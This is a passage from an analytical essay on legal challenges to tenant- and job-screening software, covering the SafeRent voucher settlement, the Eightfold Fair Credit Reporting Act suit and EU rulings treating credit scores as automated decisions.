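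CrimSAFE gave landlords less choice than the 144 cells suggest. CoreLogic put certain traffic accidents in the same category as vandalism and property damage, although it conceded that the accidents had no bearing on whether someone would be a good tenant. A landlord could not exclude vandals without also excluding people who had been in those accidents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Judge Bryant pointed this out in 2020 when she let the case go to trial.

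Suppose a landlord enters five years for that category because of vandalism, and the software flags an applicant over a traffic accident. The landlord chose the five years, but CoreLogic's grouping made the accident count. This argument could not help Mikhail because WinnResidential had chosen to count pending theft charges like his. An applicant with a traffic record would have a better claim that the vendor's choice led to the rejection, though the landlord would still have made the final decision.

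The vendor's role is larger still when it designs a score, sets the pass mark and gives the landlord only the result. The vendor could still argue that the landlord's final decision came between the score and the rejection, and the Second Circuit did count that decision among the intervening choices. But if a landlord's final decision always broke the causal chain, screening companies would almost never be liable for rejections, and the Act's lack of an exemption for any class of defendant would mean little. The cat's paw argument would also be stronger, because the policy would have originated with the vendor, and a landlord who rejects people on a score he didn't design and can't explain is much closer to a mere conduit than WinnResidential was.

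## SafeRent: a rental score and applicants with housing vouchers

SafeRent, which sold CrimSAFE under an earlier name, also sells a score meant to predict how well an applicant will keep to a lease. Landlords set the rules about criminal records that CrimSAFE applied, but SafeRent chose what the score would count and how heavily. Mary Louis, a Black woman from Malden, Massachusetts, sued in May 2022 after a landlord turned her down because of a low score. She argued that the score ignored her housing voucher, a US public subsidy that pays part of a low-income tenant's rent directly to the landlord. SafeRent settled, so no court decided whether the score discriminated.

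### Sixteen years of paying on time

Louis wanted to rent at Granada Highlands, an apartment complex run by Metropolitan Management Group. On 27 May 2021 Metropolitan emailed her that its screening service "has denied your tenancy" because her SafeRent Score was too low. On 6 July she offered references from two landlords to show she had paid her rent on time or early for at least 16 years. Four minutes later Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". It suggested she apply again when she felt the result would be different.

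This account comes from the plaintiffs' amended complaint (Community Action Agency of Somerville, 2022). The agency, a nonprofit that helps voucher holders find homes, sued alongside Louis. Four minutes is hardly long enough to call a landlord, so if the account is right, the score effectively determined the outcome, even though Metropolitan could have chosen to hear appeals. Louis moved into a flat that cost $200 a month more, in an area with more crime. Her voucher pays about 69% of her rent.

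Monica Douglas, the other tenant who sued, did get her rejection reversed. She had applied to Corcoran Management Company because of a shooting where she lived. In July 2021 her screening came back as "deny", partly because of an eviction. She explained that the landlord who evicted her had wanted the flat for a relative, and that she had a good record of more than 26 years with another landlord. Corcoran accepted her only after a local housing group helped her with a second appeal, and she had to stay in her old home until November.

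Delays like this are especially harmful to voucher holders, who initially have 120 days to find a home. If they don't find one in time and the housing authority refuses an extension, they lose the voucher. The Somerville agency said it could not regularly encourage clients to apply to landlords that used SafeRent, because they would probably be refused and waste some of that time.

### How the score was built

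A vendor typically builds a tenant score by using records of past tenancies to find which facts about applicants predicted trouble, then giving each fact a weight. SafeRent advertised that it selected and weighted factors by "their statistical significance in predicting lease performance". The score was between 200 and 800. SafeRent disclosed that the factors included credit bureau data and scores, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment performance and evictions, but it did not disclose the weights.

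In an example with invented numbers, every applicant starts at 650. An unpaid store card takes off 90 points, a late car loan 50 and an eviction 120. An applicant with the card debt and the late loan scores 510, and fails if the landlord's minimum is 550. Sixteen years of punctual rent would not help her unless the payments appeared in the vendor's data. The complaint alleges that SafeRent had some data on rent payments, but that the data did not cover most tenancies.

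Landlords chose the minimum score in consultation with SafeRent. They could also set a range just below it in which they would accept applicants on conditions, commonly a larger deposit. They could not change the weights used in the score. According to the complaint, they received a score and an "approve" or "deny" without the credit and eviction records behind it. The management of one property told a legal aid group that it neither knew nor needed to know why applicants failed, and that this was fair and protected applicants' privacy. The letter from Douglas's landlord did mention her credit history and a court record, but the leasing manager had not received the details.

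### What the voucher changes

According to the complaint, housing authorities in Massachusetts pay on average 73% of a voucher holder's rent and utilities. The table applies that share to an invented rent of $2,000 and assumes that each tenant misses 5% of the payments she owes.

| | No voucher | Voucher paying 73% |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by the housing authority | $0 | $1,460 |
| Owed by the tenant | $2,000 | $540 |
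| Landlord's average monthly loss | $100 | $27 |

Only $540 of the rent depends on the voucher holder's own finances. She would have to miss nearly 19% of her payments, 3.7 times as many as the other tenant, to cost the landlord the same amount. A score that treats the two alike therefore greatly overstates how much rent the landlord stands to lose from her.

The voucher can also cover more of the rent if the tenant's income falls. Tenants with vouchers generally pay 30% of their adjusted income if the rent is within a local limit, so a tenant who owes $540 has an adjusted income of $1,800 a month. If that income fell to $1,000, her share would fall to $300 and the housing authority would pay the other $1,700. A tenant without a voucher would still owe the full $2,000.

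In its motion to dismiss, SafeRent Solutions (2022) argued that voucher holders still owe part of the rent, and that a landlord may reasonably worry about someone with a history of unpaid debts. It added that voucher holders' hardship exemptions don't protect the landlord if the tenant fails to apply in time. The table also leaves out damage and the cost of an eviction. These are good reasons for a landlord to care about a voucher holder's reliability, but they don't explain why a score should leave out the source of most of her rent.

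### Do such scores predict unpaid rent?

The argument for scoring is that past payments help predict future ones, and that landlords who use a score treat applicants consistently. SafeRent advertised that its rules "automate human judgement", and that tenants with high scores "pay on time, treat the property with care, and stay for longer periods". Human judgement is a low standard for comparison, since researchers who interviewed landlords found racial stereotypes. The Consumer Data Industry Association (2023), the trade body for companies that supply consumer data, filed a brief supporting SafeRent.

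SafeRent defended its use of credit history by citing court decisions and a handbook from the federal housing department, HUD. The handbook permits credit checks and says they can help show whether an applicant can pay on time. This is evidence that regulators accept the practice, but it does not measure how well credit history predicts missed rent. The government later pointed out that the handbook covers a different housing programme. HUD's guidebook for vouchers suggests that landlords consider whether applicants paid their rent and looked after their homes, but does not list credit scores.

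The complaint argues that credit scores predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind on a loan, which is different from whether a tenant will pay rent. It cites a 2019 Federal Reserve survey. Among respondents who expected to leave at least one bill unpaid, 45% expected to miss a credit card payment and 23% a rent or mortgage payment. This suggests that people in financial difficulty try to pay for their housing first, so an unpaid card is weaker evidence of future missed rent than it appears. But the survey doesn't show whether people who miss card payments are more likely than others to miss rent, which is what a landlord wants to know.

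The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) helped represent the tenants. Its litigation director, Shennan Kavanagh, said there was "no evidence such data is predictive of tenants paying rent" (NCLC, 2024). SafeRent's marketing claimed the opposite, but the passages quoted in the complaint include no error rates or default rates.

A vendor with a lot of data can also find "statistical significance" in very small differences. Suppose 5.0% of tenants in one group default and 5.3% in another. With 100,000 tenants in each group, the difference would be statistically significant, but a landlord would have to replace 1,000 tenants from the riskier group with 1,000 from the safer one to prevent three defaults. SafeRent told landlords that they could generally expect an applicant scoring 395 to outperform one scoring 385, but that statement doesn't indicate how much riskier the lower-scoring applicant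 is.

A useful test would compare applicants' scores with their later rent payments, separately for voucher holders. It would need tenants with low scores, who are scarce because landlords turn low-scoring applicants away. A vendor could look for them at properties with low minimum scores or among tenants of landlords such as Corcoran that sometimes make exceptions. The test should also measure how much money landlords lose, because a score could correctly predict that a voucher holder will miss payments but overstate the loss.

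### July 2023: why the vendor could be sued

SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because landlords make the housing decisions. They set the minimum score and can make exceptions, as Douglas's landlord did. Judge Angel Kelley rejected this argument in her *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (26 July 2023). She pointed out that the Act bans certain conduct and does not limit liability to those who make housing decisions.

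At that stage Judge Kelley had to assume that the factual allegations were true. According to those allegations, SafeRent issued an accept or decline result from a formula that landlords could neither see nor change, and a landlord said it could not override the result. On those facts, she found it plausible that SafeRent effectively controlled the decision. She also allowed the claims under Massachusetts housing discrimination law to proceed, because that law covers those who aid discrimination as well as those who commit it. It also bans discrimination against people who receive housing assistance, so Louis could challenge the score's effect on voucher holders of every race.

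The tenants had no figures on SafeRent Scores by race, so they relied on credit scores in the general population for their racial claims. In October 2021, 45.1% of Black consumers, 31.5% of Hispanic consumers and 18.3% of white consumers had subprime scores, which are low enough for lenders to offer worse terms. If a landlord rejected everyone with a subprime score, the impact ratio would be about 0.67 for Black applicants and 0.84 for Hispanic applicants.

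SafeRent objected that its score included more than credit history and that the tenants should have compared voucher holders with one another. The second objection is serious because white voucher holders also have low incomes, so the racial gap among voucher holders may be smaller than in the whole population. SafeRent added that housing authorities may refuse vouchers to people with poor credit, in which case voucher holders might have better credit than other people on low incomes. Judge Kelley considered the general figures sufficient to let the case continue, partly because the tenants could not be expected to know the weights that SafeRent kept secret. The tenants would have needed much better evidence at a trial.

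She dismissed only the two claims under the state's consumer protection law. Those claims required conduct that was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and the tenants had not alleged facts showing conduct that serious. All the claims against Metropolitan survived.

Judge Kelley also let the Somerville agency stay in the case because the score made it spend more time finding homes for its clients. That argument has become harder to make since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on standing.

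The federal government had supported the tenants' legal arguments, but took no position on whether SafeRent had broken the law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2023), filed that January with HUD, argued that the Act applies to screening companies, as the government later argued in the CrimSAFE appeal. It also argued that tenants need not prove a statistical disparity in SafeRent's own results before they can see its data. HUD's general counsel, Damon Smith, said that screening policies are not exempt "just because decisions are made by algorithm", according to the Justice Department. Since the federal retreat from disparate impact in employment, tenants bringing a similar case can't count on the same support.

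### What SafeRent agreed to

The two sides signed a settlement in March 2024, and Judge Kelley approved it on 20 November. SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, of which $1.1 million went to the tenants' lawyers. The remaining $1.175 million had to cover the cost of running the settlement, $10,000 each for Louis and Douglas, and payments to other voucher holders in Massachusetts whom landlords had rejected because of their scores.

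The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) also changed the product for five years. SafeRent sold several versions of the score, including "affordable", "market" and "no-credit" models. It can no longer give a score or an accept or decline recommendation to a landlord who uses the "affordable" model. A landlord who wants a score from the "market" or "no-credit" model must certify that the applicant is not using a voucher. Without that certification, the landlord gets only the underlying information. The changes had to begin within 12 months of the signing, so they should end by about March 2030.

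The agreement allows SafeRent to give landlords a new tenant score for voucher holders if the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another organization both sides accept, finds the score valid for that group. This requirement is a better safeguard than a general test of accuracy, because a score that works well for most renters could still work badly for people with vouchers. The agreement does not define "valid", so the finding depends heavily on whether the reviewer looks at missed payments, money lost, racial disparities or all three.

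The settlement also leaves a large gap, because SafeRent may still pass on an ordinary credit score from another company, such as a FICO score, if it names the source. A landlord could set a minimum FICO score and reject Louis for much the same reasons as before. She would at least know more clearly what had counted against her, and the landlord would have more information if he or she reconsidered. But the experiments with landlords suggest that more detail does not necessarily make them more lenient.

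SafeRent denied wrongdoing. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) says the settlement is not evidence of liability, so another tenant could not use it to prove that the score discriminates. The order also dismissed the claims against SafeRent. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* says the settlement resolved the claims against Metropolitan too, although Metropolitan was not a party to it.

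The Clearinghouse recorded no further developments as of May 2025. Cohen Milstein, the tenants' law firm, now lists the lawsuit as a past case in *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, which mentions no validated replacement score. The payments were limited to Massachusetts, but the restrictions on scoring apply nationwide, according to an article the firm republished.

Other software can exclude voucher holders before a landlord screens them. In July 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) announced a settlement with Tenant Turner, whose software lets applicants book their own viewings. The company had already removed a function that let landlords block voucher holders from booking.

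### Who chose the criterion

Six days before Judge Kelley's ruling, Judge Bryant ruled for the same company in a case about CrimSAFE. Judge Kelley noted that the earlier decision followed a trial and concerned a different product. The main difference between the two products is who decided what would count against an applicant.

| Choice | CrimSAFE | SafeRent Score |
|---|---|---|
| What counted against an applicant | Landlord, within the vendor's categories | Vendor |
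| How heavily it counted | Landlord, by setting the number of years | Vendor, with undisclosed weights |
| Where to draw the line | Landlord | Landlord, in consultation with the vendor |
| Whether to accept the applicant | Landlord | Landlord |

In the CrimSAFE appeal, the Second Circuit treated the landlord's choices, not the software, as the cause of the rejection. SafeRent could make the same argument, since a landlord chose the minimum score and then refused the applicant. Douglas's case would support that argument. Corcoran heard Douglas's appeal but Metropolitan would not hear one from Louis, so what happened to Louis was partly due to Metropolitan's own policy.

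But Orrick's *Second Circuit finds no Fair Housing Act liability* (2026) notes that in the CrimSAFE case the landlord had also chosen the criteria. Louis could answer that Metropolitan never chose to disregard vouchers when it set a minimum score. Suppose two applicants both score 480, and one has a voucher that pays 73% of the rent. Any minimum accepts both or rejects both, so the landlord can't correct for the score's omission of vouchers by changing the minimum. Because the vendor chose the weights, Louis would also have a stronger version of the cat's paw argument that failed against CrimSAFE.

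The score had different versions, which complicates this argument. If Metropolitan could have used the "affordable" model for voucher holders but picked another, it chose part of the criterion. The settlement does not specify how the models differed or which one Metropolitan used.

Louis would also have had to show that the missing voucher changed her result. With a score of 480 and a minimum of 500, for example, she would have passed if counting the voucher added 40 points, but still failed if it added only ten. Her complaint gave neither her score nor Metropolitan's minimum, and only SafeRent could have recalculated the score.

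The Second Circuit's decision does not bind federal courts in Massachusetts. Even under its reasoning, a vendor that hides its score's weights should have a weaker defence than CoreLogic had. The tenants' best evidence that the landlord had little say in the final decision would be messages like the one Louis received, in which the landlord said it could not override the score.

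## Eightfold and the right to see the file

Carmen Arroyo and Mary Louis both argued that screening software discriminated. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970, gives rejected applicants a claim that doesn't require them to show that the software harmed one group more than another. The Act regulates the accuracy of reports, who receives them and whether applicants can see them. It plainly covers tenant screening reports. The main question in a lawsuit against the vendor Eightfold AI is whether the Act also covers the scores that hiring software gives job applicants.

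### What the Act gives a rejected applicant

Most of the Act's duties fall on consumer reporting agencies, companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply consumer reports to others. Such a company must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". It must leave out most unfavourable information more than seven years old, apart from criminal convictions. If an applicant asks for her file, the company must show her the information in it and name the sources. If she disputes an item, the company must investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or can't verify.

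The adverse action notice a landlord sends after a rejection must name the screening company and explain that the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute it. An employer must do more. Before ordering a report, it must tell the applicant in a separate document and get her permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must send her a copy and a summary of her rights. Fisher Phillips (2026), a law firm that represents employers, tells them to wait a reasonable time before making the rejection final. So a job applicant, unlike a tenant, should have a chance to correct a mistake before the rejection is final.

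Neither applicant has a right to be reconsidered. If a report wrongly lists an eviction and the screening company deletes it, the applicant can have the company notify the landlord, but the landlord doesn't have to change the decision or hold the flat. If the screening company was negligent, she can sue it for her losses. If it broke the law wilfully, she can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, and possibly punitive damages.

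The right to dispute an item also covers only the facts. If a company takes 120 points off an applicant's score for an eviction that really happened, she can't use the Act to argue that 50 would have been fairer. She may not even learn the score, because the Act does not generally require a company to include "risk scores or predictors" when it discloses a file. European law comes closer to a right to an explanation.

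### How someone else's record gets into a report

Screening companies buy court records in bulk and use software to decide which ones belong to an applicant. Court records seldom include a Social Security number, and eviction records often lack a date of birth too, so there may be only a name and an address to compare.

Suppose a database holds criminal records on 40 million people, and one person in 100,000 has the applicant's name. About 400 people in the database will share it. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, about seven were born in the same year as the applicant, but the chance that any of them was born on the same day is only about 2%. Requiring the full date of birth to match therefore removes nearly all the false matches. For a name ten times as common, the chance of a false match would still be about 17%.

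In 2018 the screening company RealPage paid $3 million to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it matched applicants to criminal records too loosely. The FTC said the software could link a record to an applicant if the last name matched exactly and the first name, middle name or date of birth matched only roughly. Loose matching is especially risky for Hispanic, Black and Asian applicants, because surnames in those groups are less varied. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) made this point in a 2021 opinion that warned companies not to match records by name alone. It withdrew the opinion in 2025.

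Strict matching can also miss the record of someone who has married, uses a nickname or appears in a court's files under a misspelling. *The Problem with Criminal Records* (Lageson and Stewart, 2024) compared commercial background checks on 101 people in New Jersey with their official state records. In the checks from a service regulated under the Act, 60% of the participants had at least one entry that the state record did not support, and 90% had at least one omission. The sample was small and came from one state, and not all the false entries came from wrong-person matches. But the high rates of both errors suggest that companies haven't simply accepted more false matches in return for complete records.

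A record can also mislead when it belongs to the right person. *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records* (Porton, Gromis and Desmond, 2020) examined 3.6 million eviction court records from 12 states. On average, 22% of a state's records were ambiguous about how the case ended or misrepresented the tenant's history. A screening company that copied such a record perfectly would still mislead the landlord. Its copy would also be out of date if a judge later dismissed or sealed the case and no one updated it.

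### TransUnion's eviction records

TransUnion, one of the three big US credit bureaus, also owns a rental screening company. In October 2023 the FTC and the CFPB sued both companies over the accuracy of their tenant reports. The agencies alleged that the screening company had no reasonable procedures to stop it from listing the same eviction case more than once, reporting the wrong outcome or including sealed cases. A landlord who saw one case listed three times could easily think that three landlords had tried to evict the applicant.

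The agencies also alleged that the companies did not tell applicants which outside firms had supplied the eviction and criminal records. This matters because correcting one report doesn't correct the supplier's database. Another screening company that buys from the same supplier can repeat the error, and the tenant would have to dispute it again when she next applies for a flat.

TransUnion settled for $15 million, including $11 million for consumers and a $4 million penalty. The allegations never went to trial. The action shows the Act has some force in housing, but it came long after many of the affected tenants had needed a home.

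Even a dispute that goes smoothly is slow compared with the rental market. Suppose a landlord turns an applicant down on 1 June. She gets the report on 5 June and disputes an eviction the same day, and the company deletes it on 5 July. At a rent of $2,000 a month, keeping the flat empty for her would have cost the landlord more than $2,000, so someone else has almost certainly moved in. Carmen Arroyo's attempt to get her son's file from CoreLogic took far longer. Requiring landlords to show applicants the report before rejecting them, as employers must, would help with obvious errors such as a stranger's date of birth. The delay might cost a few days' rent.

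### The suit against Eightfold

Eightfold, based in Santa Clara, California, sells hiring software to more than 100 companies. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued it in a California state court on 20 January 2026. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) argues that Eightfold's match scores are consumer reports and that the company supplied them without following the Act or a similar California law. It does not allege discrimination. One of their lawyers is Jenny Yang, a former chair of the EEOC.

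Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal, through a web address that included Eightfold's name. Bhaumik, who has more than ten years' experience in project management, applied to Microsoft in July 2025 for a job in responsible AI and received an automated rejection two days later. Neither got an interview for any job she applied for through Eightfold. They don't say what scores they received or identify any errors in their profiles, and by their account they had no way to find out.

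The score runs from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. The complaint describes the calculation, drawing on a post by an Eightfold engineer. The software first converts the résumé and the job posting into embeddings, which help it match people who may do similar work under different titles, such as a machine learning engineer at a fintech company and a data scientist at an insurer. It then calculates more specific features, such as how many of the required skills the applicant has, what job titles she may hold in future, how similar her past employers are to this one, and how closely she resembles the hiring manager and successful employees in the same job. Finally, a model trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs combines these features to predict success. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that employers typically look only at the highly ranked candidates, which would mean that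 a low score often amounts to a rejection.

### Where the data came from

The plaintiffs' best argument is that Eightfold adds information the applicant never submitted. They say its privacy policy lists LinkedIn, GitHub and the programming forum Stack Overflow as sources for candidate profiles. If the software attached a stranger's GitHub account to an applicant with the same name, that would be the kind of hidden error the Act exists to correct, like a stranger's eviction on a tenant's report. Unlike the applicant, the tenant would get a notice telling her which company to ask.

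Some of the other allegations have less support. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold also used location data, device activity and cookies to assess them, but they allege this only "upon information and belief", meaning they suspect it but don't yet have proof. They also quote Eightfold's privacy policy on inferences about applicants' "behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". California's privacy statute uses almost the same words to define a category of personal information, and many companies copy them into their policies, so the phrase is weak evidence of what goes into the match score.

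Eightfold denies the allegations. It says its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers", according to Epstein Becker Green (2026), another law firm that advises employers. This doesn't fully settle the matter, because a candidate who posts a public LinkedIn profile shares it intentionally, but not necessarily with every employer she applies to.

### A report or a tool

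In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argued that employers build its software into their own hiring systems for internal use, and that the Act does not cover software that analyses what applicants have provided. An employer that wrote its own program to rank applications would not be a consumer reporting agency, and on this view a vendor that sells such a program to an employer shouldn't be one either.

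*Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae* (2019) helps the defence. It was decided by the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal judges in California. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, licensed them a program that assessed whether a loan met its standards. The program wrongly indicated that a couple had been through a foreclosure. The Ninth Circuit held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency, because it had supplied a tool that the lenders themselves used to evaluate borrowers. Kistler and Bhaumik can answer that Fannie Mae's program worked on credit reports the lenders had ordered, whereas Eightfold allegedly gathers information itself. They can add that Eightfold sells the evaluation, while Fannie Mae's purpose was to buy mortgages.

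Jon Polenberg, a business trial lawyer in Florida, makes a similar argument for the defence in TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*. He sensibly says the court should ask who gathered the information, who delivered the report and who controlled the system. He is less convincing when he says the Act does not regulate tools that produce an output on demand, because a tenant screening company also produces its report when a landlord asks for one. He also compares Eightfold to a company that sells database software, but a database does not predict which applicants will succeed.

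The answer may depend on which data the software uses:

| Data behind the score | Best argument for the plaintiffs | Best argument for Eightfold |
|---|---|---|
| The application and the job posting | The vendor evaluates the applicant for someone else | The employer is using a tool on its own records |
| Other people's careers, used to train the model | The vendor assembled them to produce scores for sale | They are not information about this applicant |
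| The applicant's profiles on other sites | The vendor added facts she did not submit | She or the employer chose to share them |

The plaintiffs are weakest in the first case and strongest in the third. Epstein Becker Green also pointed to a possible defence. The Act exempts reports based solely on the reporter's own "transactions or experiences" with a person, such as a former landlord's account of how a tenant paid him. Eightfold would find this exemption hard to use if it drew on other websites, because of the word "solely". Even information from the application may not qualify, since the applicant was dealing mainly with the employer.

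### The guidance the Bureau withdrew

In October 2024 the CFPB published guidance that supported the plaintiffs' reading in the second and third cases. Under the guidance, a company could count as a consumer reporting agency if it collected data about people to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers, or if it generated such scores with data from public sources or other employers. The CFPB withdrew the guidance in May 2025, according to FindLaw.

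The withdrawal could affect how much Eightfold would have to pay, although it did not change the Act, which a court would have interpreted for itself anyway. The $100 to $1,000 per violation is available only if the company acted wilfully, and under *Safeco v. Burr*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision, a company that follows a mistaken but reasonable reading of the Act has not acted wilfully. Eightfold can argue that the applications to PayPal and Microsoft that the plaintiffs date precisely all came after the withdrawal. The plaintiffs can reply that the guidance had already warned the company, and that both plaintiffs had been applying through its software for years. If the class had a million members with one violation each, wilful violations would cost Eightfold between $100 million and $1 billion, rather than only proven losses.

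Eightfold moved the case to federal court in the Northern District of California (No. 3:26-cv-1768), according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on the motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled by early September, when Epstein Becker Green described the case. If she denies the motion, the plaintiffs will still have to prove where the data came from.

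### What applicants would gain

If match scores are consumer reports, an employer would need applicants' permission to get them. Before rejecting anyone because of a low score, even by leaving an application unread, it would also have to send that person a copy of the report. For a job with 500 applicants, that could mean hundreds of copies. More than 95% of US employers already run background checks, according to the Bloomberg Government commentary *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law. What Employers Must Know* (2026), so most know the procedure. But they often check only the people they are about to hire. Doing this for every applicant would be a much larger task, though software could send the copies.

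An applicant who learned that the software had scored her 1.5 because it missed her last job could have the mistake corrected. If the score was instead due to her not resembling the hiring manager, she would have no factual error to dispute, but she would still have a record of the score, which most of the people who joined the case against Workday lack.

A vendor could also respond by using only the application and the job posting, which would strengthen its position under *Zabriskie*. Its customers might then not have to give applicants a copy, but a stranger's online profile could no longer lower an applicant's score.

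## SCHUFA: when European law treats a score as the decision

In the Eightfold case, a California court has to consider whether a match score is a report on the applicant or just the output of a tool. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that under European data protection law a score can itself be a decision about the person scored. The case was about a refused loan, but SCHUFA, the German credit agency that had scored the borrower, argued, as many vendors of screening software do, that it only supplied information and its customer made the decision.

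### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. The preamble's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention".

A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the outcome. It must also tell them that it is making automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

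The word "solely" in Article 22 seemed to leave a gap. Suppose a vendor scores prospective tenants, and a letting agent turns down everyone below 550. The vendor says it decided nothing, and the landlord says a human decided. If both are right, the article covers neither of them. The applicant can't get an explanation either, because the vendor doesn't owe her one and the landlord doesn't know how the vendor calculated the score.

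### The loan and the ruling

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to say which factors it had used or how heavily each counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

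OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse, who declined to order SCHUFA to do more. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

The CJEU ruled that a SCHUFA score could itself count as an automated decision if it met three conditions. First, there had to be a decision, a term the CJEU considered broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Second, the decision had to be solely automated, which the calculation was. Third, it had to affect the person significantly, and here the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

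The CJEU looked for human involvement in producing the score, where there was none, and treated the banks' behaviour as evidence of how much the score mattered. Article 22 therefore still covers the scorer when a bank has a loan officer who nearly always follows the score.

The judges also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, so a company that produces decisive scores needs one of the three exceptions. The CJEU did not decide whether SCHUFA had one. German law allowed the use of credit scores under certain conditions, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that this was enough, because the law regulated using a score but not producing one. The case went back to Wiesbaden to settle that question, according to the law firm Michalsons.

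### Why the scorer has to answer

SCHUFA chose the factors and weights, and the banks generally did not know them. If the bank's refusal alone had counted as a decision, OQ would have had a right to an explanation only from the bank, which couldn't give one. The CJEU called this a "lacuna in legal protection", and its ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that has the information.

The exceptions in Article 22 are hard for a scorer to use. It usually has no contract with the applicant. The article refers to a contract with "a data controller", so the scorer might be able to rely on the applicant's contract with the bank or landlord, but it would still have to show that an automated score was necessary for that contract. Consent must be freely given, and someone who needs a flat cannot easily refuse. The remaining exception is national legislation, which must include safeguards for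 the applicant.

Human intervention also achieves less at the scorer than it would at the bank, because a SCHUFA employee could correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score but could not grant the loan.

The US court in the CrimSAFE appeal instead treated the landlord's choices as the cause of the rejection. The two rulings don't conflict, because the US case concerned discrimination. But under the European ruling, a vendor is in a worse position if its customer simply follows the output, while the US claim against CoreLogic failed even though the landlord had done so.

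### How far the ruling reaches

No court appears to have applied SCHUFA to a match score or a tenant score yet, but lawyers quickly saw that the ruling might reach beyond lending. In *Who is making the (automated) decisions*, the law firm Bristows reads it as extending Article 22 to service providers that generate scores. Law360 titled its piece *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

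Tenant scores are the closer match because a company such as SafeRent, like SCHUFA, sells a prediction to a customer who then decides whether to sign a contract. If landlords refuse nearly everyone who scores below the minimum, there seems to be no important difference between the two. Mary Louis's landlord told her it could not override the result, and a message like that would be excellent evidence in a European case. CrimSAFE is harder to compare with SCHUFA because it applied a rule the landlord had chosen and made no prediction.

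The preamble mentions e-recruiting, which helps applicants who are given match scores. But many hiring vendors have a different legal role from SCHUFA's. The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles data on a controller's instructions. SCHUFA was a controller that sent its scores to other controllers. A vendor that scores applicants on an employer's instructions may be only a processor. The score is then part of the employer's own decision-making, and the employer is responsible for it. A vendor looks more like SCHUFA if it gathers its own information on applicants, as Eightfold allegedly does, or reuses one person's test results for many employers, as pymetrics did.

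It is also harder to prove that employers draw strongly on a score. Banks refused almost everyone with a low SCHUFA score, which suggested that they relied on it, because they presumably accept many other applicants. Employers reject nearly everybody. If 250 people apply for a job, the software labels 50 of them "strong" and 200 "low", and the recruiter interviews five, at least 195 of the "low" applicants will be rejected even if the recruiter ignores the labels.

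| | "Strong" applicants interviewed | "Low" applicants interviewed | "Low" applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter ignores the labels | 1 of 50 | 4 of 200 | 98% |
| Recruiter reads only the "strong" files | 5 of 50 | 0 of 200 | 100% |

The rejection rate for "low" applicants is almost the same in both cases, but the label determined who got an interview in only one. To tell the cases apart, a court would need to compare interview rates between the labels over many jobs, or see logs of which files recruiters opened.

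The CJEU did not define how "strongly" a lender must draw on a score for the score to count as a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behaved. A court considering a different market could hear different evidence. The same match score might count as a decision at an employer that never opens low-scoring applications, but not at one that reads them all, so a vendor's duties could depend on employers' habits that it doesn't monitor.

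### A phone contract for €10 a month

The next major ruling concerned what a person can find out. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency explained only that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it provided suggested that her credit standing was very good. It argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

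An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR. CK tried to enforce the ruling, but the city of Vienna refused, saying the agency had done enough, although the agency had disclosed nothing more since the ruling. CK went to court again, and an expert the court appointed thought she should get the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the agency's account.

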